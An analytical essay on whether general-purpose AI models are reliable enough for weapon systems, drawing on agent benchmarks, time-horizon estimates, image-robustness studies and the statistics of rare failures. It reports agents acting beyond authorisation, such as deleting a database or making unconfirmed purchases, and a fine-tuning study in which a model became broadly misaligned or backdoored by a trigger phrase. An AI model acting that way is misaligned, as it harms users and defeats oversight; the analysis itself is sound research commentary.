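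Inconsistency makes an ordinary success rate misleading. If an agent succeeds at a task on 80 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. A developer who wants to show what a model can do will prefer the first figure, but a commander who needs it to work every time should ask for the second.

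Rabanser and colleagues also averaged their measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, this score rose much less than accuracy, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Since the same general-purpose models were tested on both benchmarks, that would fit the idea that the openness of the surroundings affects reliability separately from the model's breadth. However, the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The newest models in the study were of the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

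### The same request in other words

Two sentences that mean the same thing but are worded differently reach the network as different tokens, so its calculations differ from the first step. Training tends to make the results similar, because people express the same thing in many ways, but it doesn't guarantee that they match. A customer who writes "end my plan" may therefore get a different outcome from one who writes "cancel my subscription".

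To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues had another model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. If accuracy fell from 60 to 48 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.8. Many models lost accuracy, some much more than others, though the latest were generally a little better. The same models mostly coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20 per cent of the time. Most engineers would expect the reverse. A likely reason is that a failed tool call produces an error message, which the agent can use to detect the problem, while a paraphrase comes with no such warning.

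A successful trial is weaker evidence of reliability when a weapon takes orders through a language model. An officer can phrase an order in ordinary English in thousands of ways, and under stress may choose one that nobody tested. A Phalanx crew changes modes with a control that has a few positions, so testers can try them all.

### From usually to reliably

Long tasks give a model more opportunities to make mistakes. Its earlier output becomes part of its input, so the thirtieth step can rely on a mistake made in the third. The model may also correct the mistake, and its success on long tasks depends on how often it does so.

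*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. METR finds out how long human experts take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts, from a fitted curve, that the model will succeed half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 per cent of the time.

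In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that would take a person two working days. Its 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares with earlier forecasts. The model could therefore succeed four times in five only on tasks of about three hours or less, and weapons need to be far more reliable than that.

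Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to connect the two figures. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, as it would if a task were a chain of steps and any of them could end the attempt. This is the constant failure rate λ from the reliability formula. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, which acts as a half-life, the chance of success on a task of length t is

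S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the longest task at which the agent reaches a success rate S is

t = h × log₂(1/S).

With a half-life of 16 hours, that gives about 5 hours at 80 per cent and 1.4 minutes at 99.9 per cent.

The measured 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the 5 hours the model predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since accepted that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds, rather than staying constant. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicts on tasks longer than the 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. A mixture of tasks an agent can and can't do could produce this pattern, because the agent soon fails at those it can't do, and the attempts still under way are mostly at those it can.

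A common way to allow for a falling rate is to add an exponent k below 1:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Both of Mythos Preview's figures fit if k is about 0.69, and they also fit the S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. The table extends all three curves to success rates that nobody has measured.

| Success rate | Constant rate of failure | Logistic curve | Falling rate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
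| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

At 99.9 per cent the estimates differ by a factor of almost 20, although two of the curves pass through the same measurements. The starting figures are uncertain too. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and if the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than estimated, the gap between it and the 80 per cent horizon is wider. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

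A minute of programming also doesn't correspond to a minute of checking targets. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The half-life model therefore can't give a failure rate for a weapon, but it does show that an AI model can complete impressive tasks 50 per cent of the time and still be very far from completing them 99.9 per cent of the time.

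### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

A 50 per cent success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance at every task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. METR found that a GPT-5 agent fell between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

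Repeated attempts help only with the third of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. If it has an even chance at each of those, its overall success rate is 50 per cent. Unlimited retries, with someone to pick out the good result, would raise that to at most 67 per cent. The agent's failures on tasks it never completes resemble systematic faults, while its failures on the mixed tasks resemble random faults, although no part has worn out.

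Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how this balance changes as tasks get longer. They used the statistical identity

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error in a model's average answer and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Take two agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The first always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails at every task one time in ten, and its error-incoherence is 0.9.

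The researchers, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tests included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

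Question difficulty could explain the result, because models reason longest about the hardest questions. The researchers partly addressed this by splitting the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The answers with longer reasoning had a larger variance share, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Using a bigger model did not reliably reduce the variance share. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share tended to grow with model size, though that trend was noisy.

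*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This has drawn strong criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's technical definition of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between this definition and the ordinary meaning. The first criticism goes a little far, but the measure should be used carefully because it doesn't capture how much error there is. A drone that attacked every tractor it saw would have an error-incoherence of 0, while a far safer drone that attacked one tractor in a thousand at random would score 0.999.

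The measure is helpful when used with an error rate. Scattered errors are less likely than consistent ones to make 500 drones fail in the same way at the same time. They are also harder to investigate, because an engineer who replays the mission may not reproduce the error.

Averaging a model's answers is a known way to reduce scatter. When the researchers averaged several answers from one OpenAI model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error were bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers would remove about 48 per cent of the error, and nearly all the remaining error would be bias. The researchers add that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt. A weapon could average 32 judgements of a target before it fires, if it has time, but it can't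 repeat and average the launch itself.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent's software checks the model's output for correctly formatted commands and passes them to another program to run. The user's instructions, including prohibitions, reach the model as text. "Do not delete the database" makes a delete command much less likely, but it doesn't block the command the way the interlock on a robot's gate stops the robot. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards the agent for finishing tasks but gives too little weight to how it does so.

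Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do.

On the airline tasks, the Princeton researchers also had a model check each agent's record against four rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and making no unauthorised changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The researchers left the score from this check out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1 per cent would still have a good average.

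Developers can prevent many unwanted actions by not giving a model the means to carry them out. A model with no delete command can't delete anything, whatever caused it to request a deletion, and a model that can only recommend targets can't fire. But people may act on its recommendations. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo only produced text, but aircraft took off in response.

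### Knowing the rules of war

Most tests of general-purpose models have nothing to do with war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap by testing 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Among the models in the paper's published table, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with an average of 95.4 per cent correct, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1 per cent. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

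The best models got about one question in 22 wrong on a test that always included the correct rule. That would be a poor record for a system that controls a weapon, but the result could overstate or understate how often such a system would fail in use.

Some questions seem too easy. One describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits apply. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. One wrong answer is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can pick the right rule without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the hard part of the decision and the part lawyers disagree on.

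Other choices may make the models look worse than they are. Many were small or already old when the results came out in May 2026, and the Claude models were all from the small Haiku line, so the results are weak evidence about the versions at the centre of that year's contract dispute. Johns and colleagues also chose not to prompt the models to reason step by step, because they thought a suitable model should "instinctively retrieve the correct doctrinal rule". But an army would have no reason to forbid reasoning when there was time for it. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, and some may still be ambiguous, although people reviewed every one.

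The researchers also counted refusals, which are relevant to the Department's fear that a model might not cooperate. Refusals were uncommon, and the leading models almost never refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku and one Llama model declined some questions about weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their violence filters. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of the 12 categories. The researchers treat every refusal as a failure, which is fair for questions about published rules, but in a live operation a model would be right to refuse an unlawful order.

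### Rapid progress and cheap checks

General-purpose models are improving quickly, so any figure for their reliability soon goes out of date. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks after the survey began, Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's chart.

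METR (2026) estimated that the 50 per cent horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, and if the curves in the table keep their shapes, the 99.9 per cent horizon would reach one hour in two to three and a half years. That is a long extrapolation, and there is reason to doubt it because reliability rose more slowly than accuracy in the Princeton tests. But it would be equally rash to assume that today's gap is permanent.

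People can also get reliable results from an error-prone model if its work is easy to check. Suppose an agent solves a programming problem half the time, and an automatic test recognises every correct solution. Ten independent attempts will include a correct one 99.9 per cent of the time. This helps explain why Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that models can complete such large software projects despite still making many mistakes.

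The checker then limits how reliable the accepted solutions are. If the agent is right half the time and the checker wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad solutions, about 1 per cent of the solutions it passes are wrong. That share rises to about 17 per cent if the checker passes 20 per cent of bad solutions, and more attempts don't change it.

Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose output a person reviews, and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". In much military work, a person can review the output. For example, a clerk can check a summary against the document, and an engineer can run a program before relying on it.

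Choosing a target is harder to check. No automatic test shows whether the man in the picture is a farmer, and checking again with the same camera and model may repeat the mistake. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship caught the error because they could go back to the intelligence behind the report, and they had time to do so because a cargo ship's voyage takes hours or days. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide can't make that check.

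## Specialist and general models compared on the same task

Researchers can test whether broad training makes a model less reliable by giving a specialist model and a broadly trained one the same task and then changing the conditions. They have done this most thoroughly with photographs of everyday objects, but have also begun to use infrared and overhead images, which are closer to what a weapon's camera records.

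### A tie at 76.2 per cent

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its standard test, a model puts each photo into one of 1,000 categories. A typical ImageNet model is a specialist that learns from about 1.28 million photos sorted into those categories and can't do any other task without further training.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. During training, it learned to pick the text that belonged to each image from 32,768 candidates. To classify photos, a user supplies the category names, and CLIP picks the one that best fits each photo. It can therefore sort images into almost any set of categories without being trained on that task, which researchers call zero-shot use.

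OpenAI's *CLIP* compares it with ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet specialist. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photos | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photos, collected in much the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles against random backgrounds | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
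| ImageNet Sketch | Black and white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photos that an older model got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The models tied on the original test, but on ObjectNet the specialist got two-thirds of its answers wrong and CLIP just over a quarter. Some of the test sets use only some of ImageNet's categories, so comparing the two models within a row is safer than comparing rows.

The last row exaggerates the gap. ImageNet-A contains only photos that ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, had misclassified, so ResNet-101 was bound to do badly. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) also points out that OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check how many of the test images were in it. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same kind of robustness in models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, which makes it less likely that CLIP did well because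 it had trained on the test images.

### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on familiar pictures is usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, so any judgement of whether a model is unusually robust has to allow for that. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent accuracy on a new test set and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is slightly more accurate on the new set, but it lost 14 points, compared with five for the first.

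They tested 204 models and fitted a curve, β, to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. The curve predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on the standard set).

If ResNet-101 is typical, an ordinary model that scores 76.2 per cent on ImageNet should score about 64.3 on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70.1 on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness there is about 5.8 points, compared with nearly 40 points on ObjectNet.

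A technique could raise ρ and still be useless, for example if it lowers accuracy on both sets but lowers it more on the standard set. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy on the new set.

Most methods meant to make models robust did not help them handle natural changes in the pictures. Only training on more varied data helped with several of these changes. It added only one or two points on newly collected photos, and some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data gained nothing.

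### Varied pictures or varied tasks?

CLIP did much better than that a year later, but it differed from an ordinary specialist in many ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of the improvement: the number of training images, their variety, the text used in training, the text used for classification, and the loss function.

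In one experiment, researchers recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos and captions, as OpenAI had trained CLIP, and another on the same photos with ordinary labels. The CLIP-style model was no more robust than the one trained on labels. In a reverse experiment, they took a varied collection of web images, replaced the captions with category labels and trained an ordinary classifier. It performed about as well as a CLIP-style model trained on the same images with their captions.

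Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of CLIP's training images explains almost all of its robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* supports this, since CLIP-style models trained only on ImageNet photos typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets.

Models built for many tasks are usually also trained on varied pictures, but the ordinary classifier in the second experiment had one task and a fixed list of labels, and it was robust because its training pictures were varied. The range of tasks a recogniser is built for therefore doesn't by itself determine how robust it is. People who want a model to do many things have more reason to collect varied pictures, but an army that had equally varied ones could in principle train a specialist on them.

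*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the paper's tests, except under natural shifts. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, reported that it was barely better than guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was. It was also worse than specialist models at telling variants of aircraft apart, which an air-defence system may need to do.

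Unlike ordinary ImageNet models, CLIP learned to recognise written words in images, which led to a new kind of error. It classified an apple as an iPod because the apple had a paper label with "iPod" written on it.

CLIP's errors also depend on the list of labels it is given. In one test, OpenAI gave it labels for race and insulting labels such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP applied the insulting labels to about 32 per cent of the pictures of people aged 20 or under, but this fell to about 9 per cent when the researchers added the label "child". The model's weights were the same both times, so a commander who edits a list of target names can change the error rate without retraining the model.

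### What fine-tuning can remove

Developers often fine-tune a general model to do one job well, which means continuing its training on examples of that job. In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024), fine-tuning a mid-sized version of CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3 to 80.7 per cent but lowered its average over five shifted sets from 58.4 to 52.8 per cent. Accuracy rose on one of the five sets and fell on the other four. Relative robustness was therefore −5.6 points. Effective robustness must have fallen by more, because a model that improves that much on ImageNet ought to improve on other sets too.

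This probably happens because fine-tuning rewards any cue that works on the new examples, including incidental ones that the broader training had discouraged. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. The loss wasn't total, however, as *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuned models were still more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

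*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed a remedy that sounds too simple to work, which is to average the weights of the general model and the tuned one:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_general + λθ_tuned,

where λ sets the mixture. The same paper also combined CLIP's outputs with those of two separately trained ImageNet models. Average accuracy under shift rose by 13.6 points for one and 6.9 for the other, with no loss on ImageNet. This suggests that specialists and general models make partly different mistakes, so a pair of them should suffer less from common causes than two copies of one network.

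A single value of λ still trades accuracy on the trained task against accuracy elsewhere. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reduces this trade-off by adjusting the mixture for each picture. The method gives the tuned model more weight when a picture resembles training pictures that the general model got wrong, which adds another 1.5 to 2 points of accuracy under distribution shift.

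### Finding people in infrared

Armies and car makers both use infrared cameras, which record heat and so work at night. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) compared a broad detector with a specialist one on infrared surveillance images of pedestrians. The broad detector had been trained only on colour photographs, to recognise 80 kinds of object. The specialist was the same detector after fine-tuning on infrared images of pedestrians. The paper also tested retraining only the detector's final layers, and averaging the weights of the broad detector and the specialist.

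They then digitally distorted the test images to imitate noise, blur and bad weather, at the highest of five severity levels. The scores below are average precision out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed people and false detections.

| Condition | Broad detector | Specialist | Only final layers retrained | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
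| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 86.8 |
| Frost | 33.3 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 75.9 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Altered contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |

The specialist beat the broad detector easily on clean images and also won under noise, blur and frost. It lost in snow, in altered brightness and above all in altered contrast, where it scored zero. (It also scored lower in fog, but that result had a margin of about ten points either way, so the difference may be chance.)

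An average can hide such a collapse. Suppose a camera's contrast is altered in a fraction s of its pictures and the rest are clean, and treat the scores as if they could be averaged directly. The specialist's overall score stays higher than the broad detector's as long as

93.7(1 − s) > 71.2(1 − s) + 47.5s,

which is true until s reaches about 32 per cent. A buyer who compared averages would therefore choose the specialist even if it were useless in three pictures out of ten.

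The mixed approaches did best overall. Across all 14 distortions, the specialist's mean score was 56.4, compared with 71.0 for the version with retrained final layers and 75.1 for the averaged detector. The averaged detector was also the best on clean images, but it did much worse than the unadapted one when contrast changed.

These distortions are artificial, and Taori and colleagues found that results on such distortions only weakly predict performance on natural changes. But the contrast problem seems to occur in real use too. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examined detectors built to find drones, a job similar to that of the anti-drone interceptors that earlier seemed the best case for autonomy. Infrared cameras automatically adjust their contrast as the scene changes, and the detectors sometimes lost a drone after an adjustment and didn't find it again.

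That study also kept the task and the network design fixed and changed only the collection of pictures used to train each detector. On test pictures from their own collections, three detectors scored between 0.685 and 0.747 out of 1, but a fourth scored 0.418. One detector scored nearly as well on pictures from another collection, but other pairings of detector and collection did much worse. Even a task description as narrow as "finds drones in infrared" leaves most of this variation unexplained.

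Published scores for specialist systems can omit the rate of false alarms. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy for a thermal target recogniser at distances of up to 5,000 metres, but acknowledges that it didn't compare accuracy with the false-alarm rate. Without that rate, a buyer can't calculate how many of the recogniser's detections would be wrong where targets are rare.

### General detectors looking down

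Overhead images have been much harder for general models. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors that accept any object name as text, all trained mainly on ground-level pictures. The detectors had no extra training for the test, which used 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories.

The best model, OWLv2, found 25 per cent of the objects, and 69 per cent of its detections were false. Its F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that were correct, was 27.6 per cent out of a possible 100. Most of the others made fewer false detections but missed more objects. One version of Grounding DINO was right in 93 per cent of its detections but found only 2 per cent of the objects. Results also varied a lot by image source, with F1 scores of 53 per cent on one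 dataset and 12 per cent on another.

Tsourveloudis did not test a specialist alongside them, so this isn't a direct comparison. But he says that today's best models may have "saturated" the dataset with the 53 per cent score, so trained specialists presumably do far better on it. These results fit the explanation of CLIP's robustness. Varied training helps only if it covers something like the conditions of use, and the detectors' broad training included few views from above, where a car's wheels aren't visible.

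One part of the experiment favours narrow systems. With all 80 names to choose from, Grounding DINO found just 218 objects. When Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of things in each picture, 3.2 on average, its F1 score rose about fifteenfold, though only to 7 per cent. This overstates the benefit of a short list, because the list included part of the answer, and a weapon's crew wouldn't know in advance what was in the picture.

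DiMeola, Walter and Xiao (2026), in *Restrict, Don't Retrain*, avoid much of that problem by using a second general model to choose which categories matter for each image, and then to find small objects that the first model missed. Results improved at each stage on four aerial datasets, provided that the first model was already competent. So cutting the list of possible answers can make a general model more reliable without retraining, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

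### A tuned language model is still broad

Fine-tuning a model to detect pedestrians at least narrows its output to boxes around people. But a language model fine-tuned for one job can still write anything, and the fine-tuning can change its behaviour on subjects that weren't in the training examples.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The latest version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions,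 while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Across the models tested, the rate was as high as 50 per cent.

The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something general about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users' programs. When the researchers trained another version to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain phrase, its answers to other questions also became harmful only when the phrase was present.

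The researchers picked the questions behind the 20 per cent figure, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use. Few developers would train a model on sabotage, but a developer who fine-tuned a language model to pick targets and tested it only on that task could miss changes of this kind. Restricting the model's output to a few fixed commands would stop it from giving dangerous advice, but the same change could still affect which command it chose.

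### The argument about safety thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a broader case against general-purpose models in the military. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the AI industry. Their argument starts with how societies have handled other dangerous technologies:

1. Society decides how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
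2. Engineers turn such limits into targets for particular functions, such as the safety integrity levels used in industry.
3. The maker must then show that the system meets the target in a specific use and specific surroundings.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have replaced this process with general capability tests and limits the companies set themselves. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. They claim that training models for general tasks instead of purely military ones "only expands the failure modes that must be accommodated for".

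Their point about specific testing is strong, and the experiments above support it. Grounding DINO does very well on a standard test with everyday photos, but that result did not predict that it would find only 218 of 86,558 objects in overhead images. The same requirement should apply to specialists, because ResNet-101's ImageNet score predicted its performance on ObjectNet just as poorly.

Khlaaf and Myers West are probably right that general models have more failure modes than specialist ones. Writing in an image can mislead CLIP and a language model can hallucinate, while a simple recogniser does neither. But having more ways to fail doesn't mean failing more often. Suppose a specialist has two failure modes that each spoil 10 per cent of its answers, and a general model has ten that each spoil 1 per cent. If no two occur together, the specialist is wrong twice as often. Khlaaf and Myers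 West cite earlier work by Khlaaf for their claim but give no failure rates for either kind of model. On ObjectNet, the broader model failed much less often.

They also write that deep networks can't solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. CLIP's results don't contradict that, but they suggest that a model trained on more varied data will meet fewer unfamiliar situations.

These results don't show that general models are safe enough. Even the weakest safety integrity level allows at most one failure in ten. On ObjectNet, CLIP was wrong 27.7 per cent of the time and ResNet-101 67.4 per cent. The standard wasn't written for labelling photographs, so the comparison is rough, but both error rates are well above that limit. Effective robustness measures a model relative to others, so a model can have the best effective robustness ever measured and still miss a fixed safety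 threshold for controlling a weapon.

There is also no agreed way to count failure modes. Misreading a label in English and misreading one in Arabic could count as one failure mode or two. Khlaaf and Myers West also worry that an attacker could sabotage a military model by tampering with the training data of the commercial model it was built from. Tests on sketches and odd camera angles don't measure that risk.

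They reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a weapon merely because it matches a pilot's average error rate. But a commander choosing between a pilot and a machine still needs to know which would hit fewer of the wrong people.

General models might be able to do some tasks that a specialist can't attempt. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, suggests that models trained on text, images and video could interpret how people and objects in a scene relate to each other, which might help a weapon to recognise someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. A recogniser whose only labels are "military truck" and "person" can't distinguish these cases. However, Boulanin warns that there are no robust methods for estimating how often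 a general model would be wrong.

Cummings opposes a general ban on AI in weapons but would keep generative AI out of weapon control entirely. One of her reasons, according to Carchidi, is that the armed forces spent about 30 years researching and developing military drones, while generative AI went into wide use without the usual middle stage of testing in increasingly realistic conditions. This is an objection to immature technology rather than to general-purpose systems as such. It could also apply to narrow systems, since Ukrainian drone makers who retrain small recognition models to keep up with new camouflage may skip much of the same testing.

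## What testing can prove about rare failures

A drone maker can run hundreds of trials without a mistake and still know little about how often the drone will fail, because a rare failure may not have come up yet. Probability limits what error-free trials can prove, and the limit is the same for a hand-coded gun and a language model.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p each time it fires, and the firings are independent. The chance of n firings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

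(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 firings without a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such test series would finish without a failure. Stricter claims require more firings without a failure.

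| Failure rate to be shown | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million | 820 years |

If one firing fails, the tester needs about 470 firings instead of 300 to show a failure rate of at most 1 per cent.

### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

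When a system has failed at least once, an exact calculation gives a range of plausible failure rates. There would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least as many failures as occurred if the true rate were at the bottom of the range, and the same chance of seeing that many or fewer if it were at the top. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements in 2003, which gives a range of 2.3 to 51.8 per cent.

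That is enough to reject a true rate as low as one in 1,000, at which the chance of two or more such shootdowns in 11 engagements would have been about one in 18,000. But the same data can't distinguish a weapon that hits a friendly aircraft in 5% of engagements from one that does so in 40%.

Even this wide range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the engagements as independent, when both shootdowns happened in the same war and the crews had similar training and equipment. People also study the 2003 war because the shootdowns happened, so a fair estimate of the Patriot's usual rate would also include campaigns in which it hit no friendly aircraft.

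### Why tests can't show extreme reliability

The most quoted target for critical equipment on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that equipment meets the target would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. With 500 copies running day and night, the test would still take nearly 700 years.

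Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one copy fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

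Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug is harder to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. This limits what testers can gain by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold.

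Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that assumption, and Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't justify it for failures this rare. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure.

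Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident a clean record should make someone who starts with no other information. On one way of modelling that ignorance, the chance that a program will run for a further t hours after t₀ clean ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

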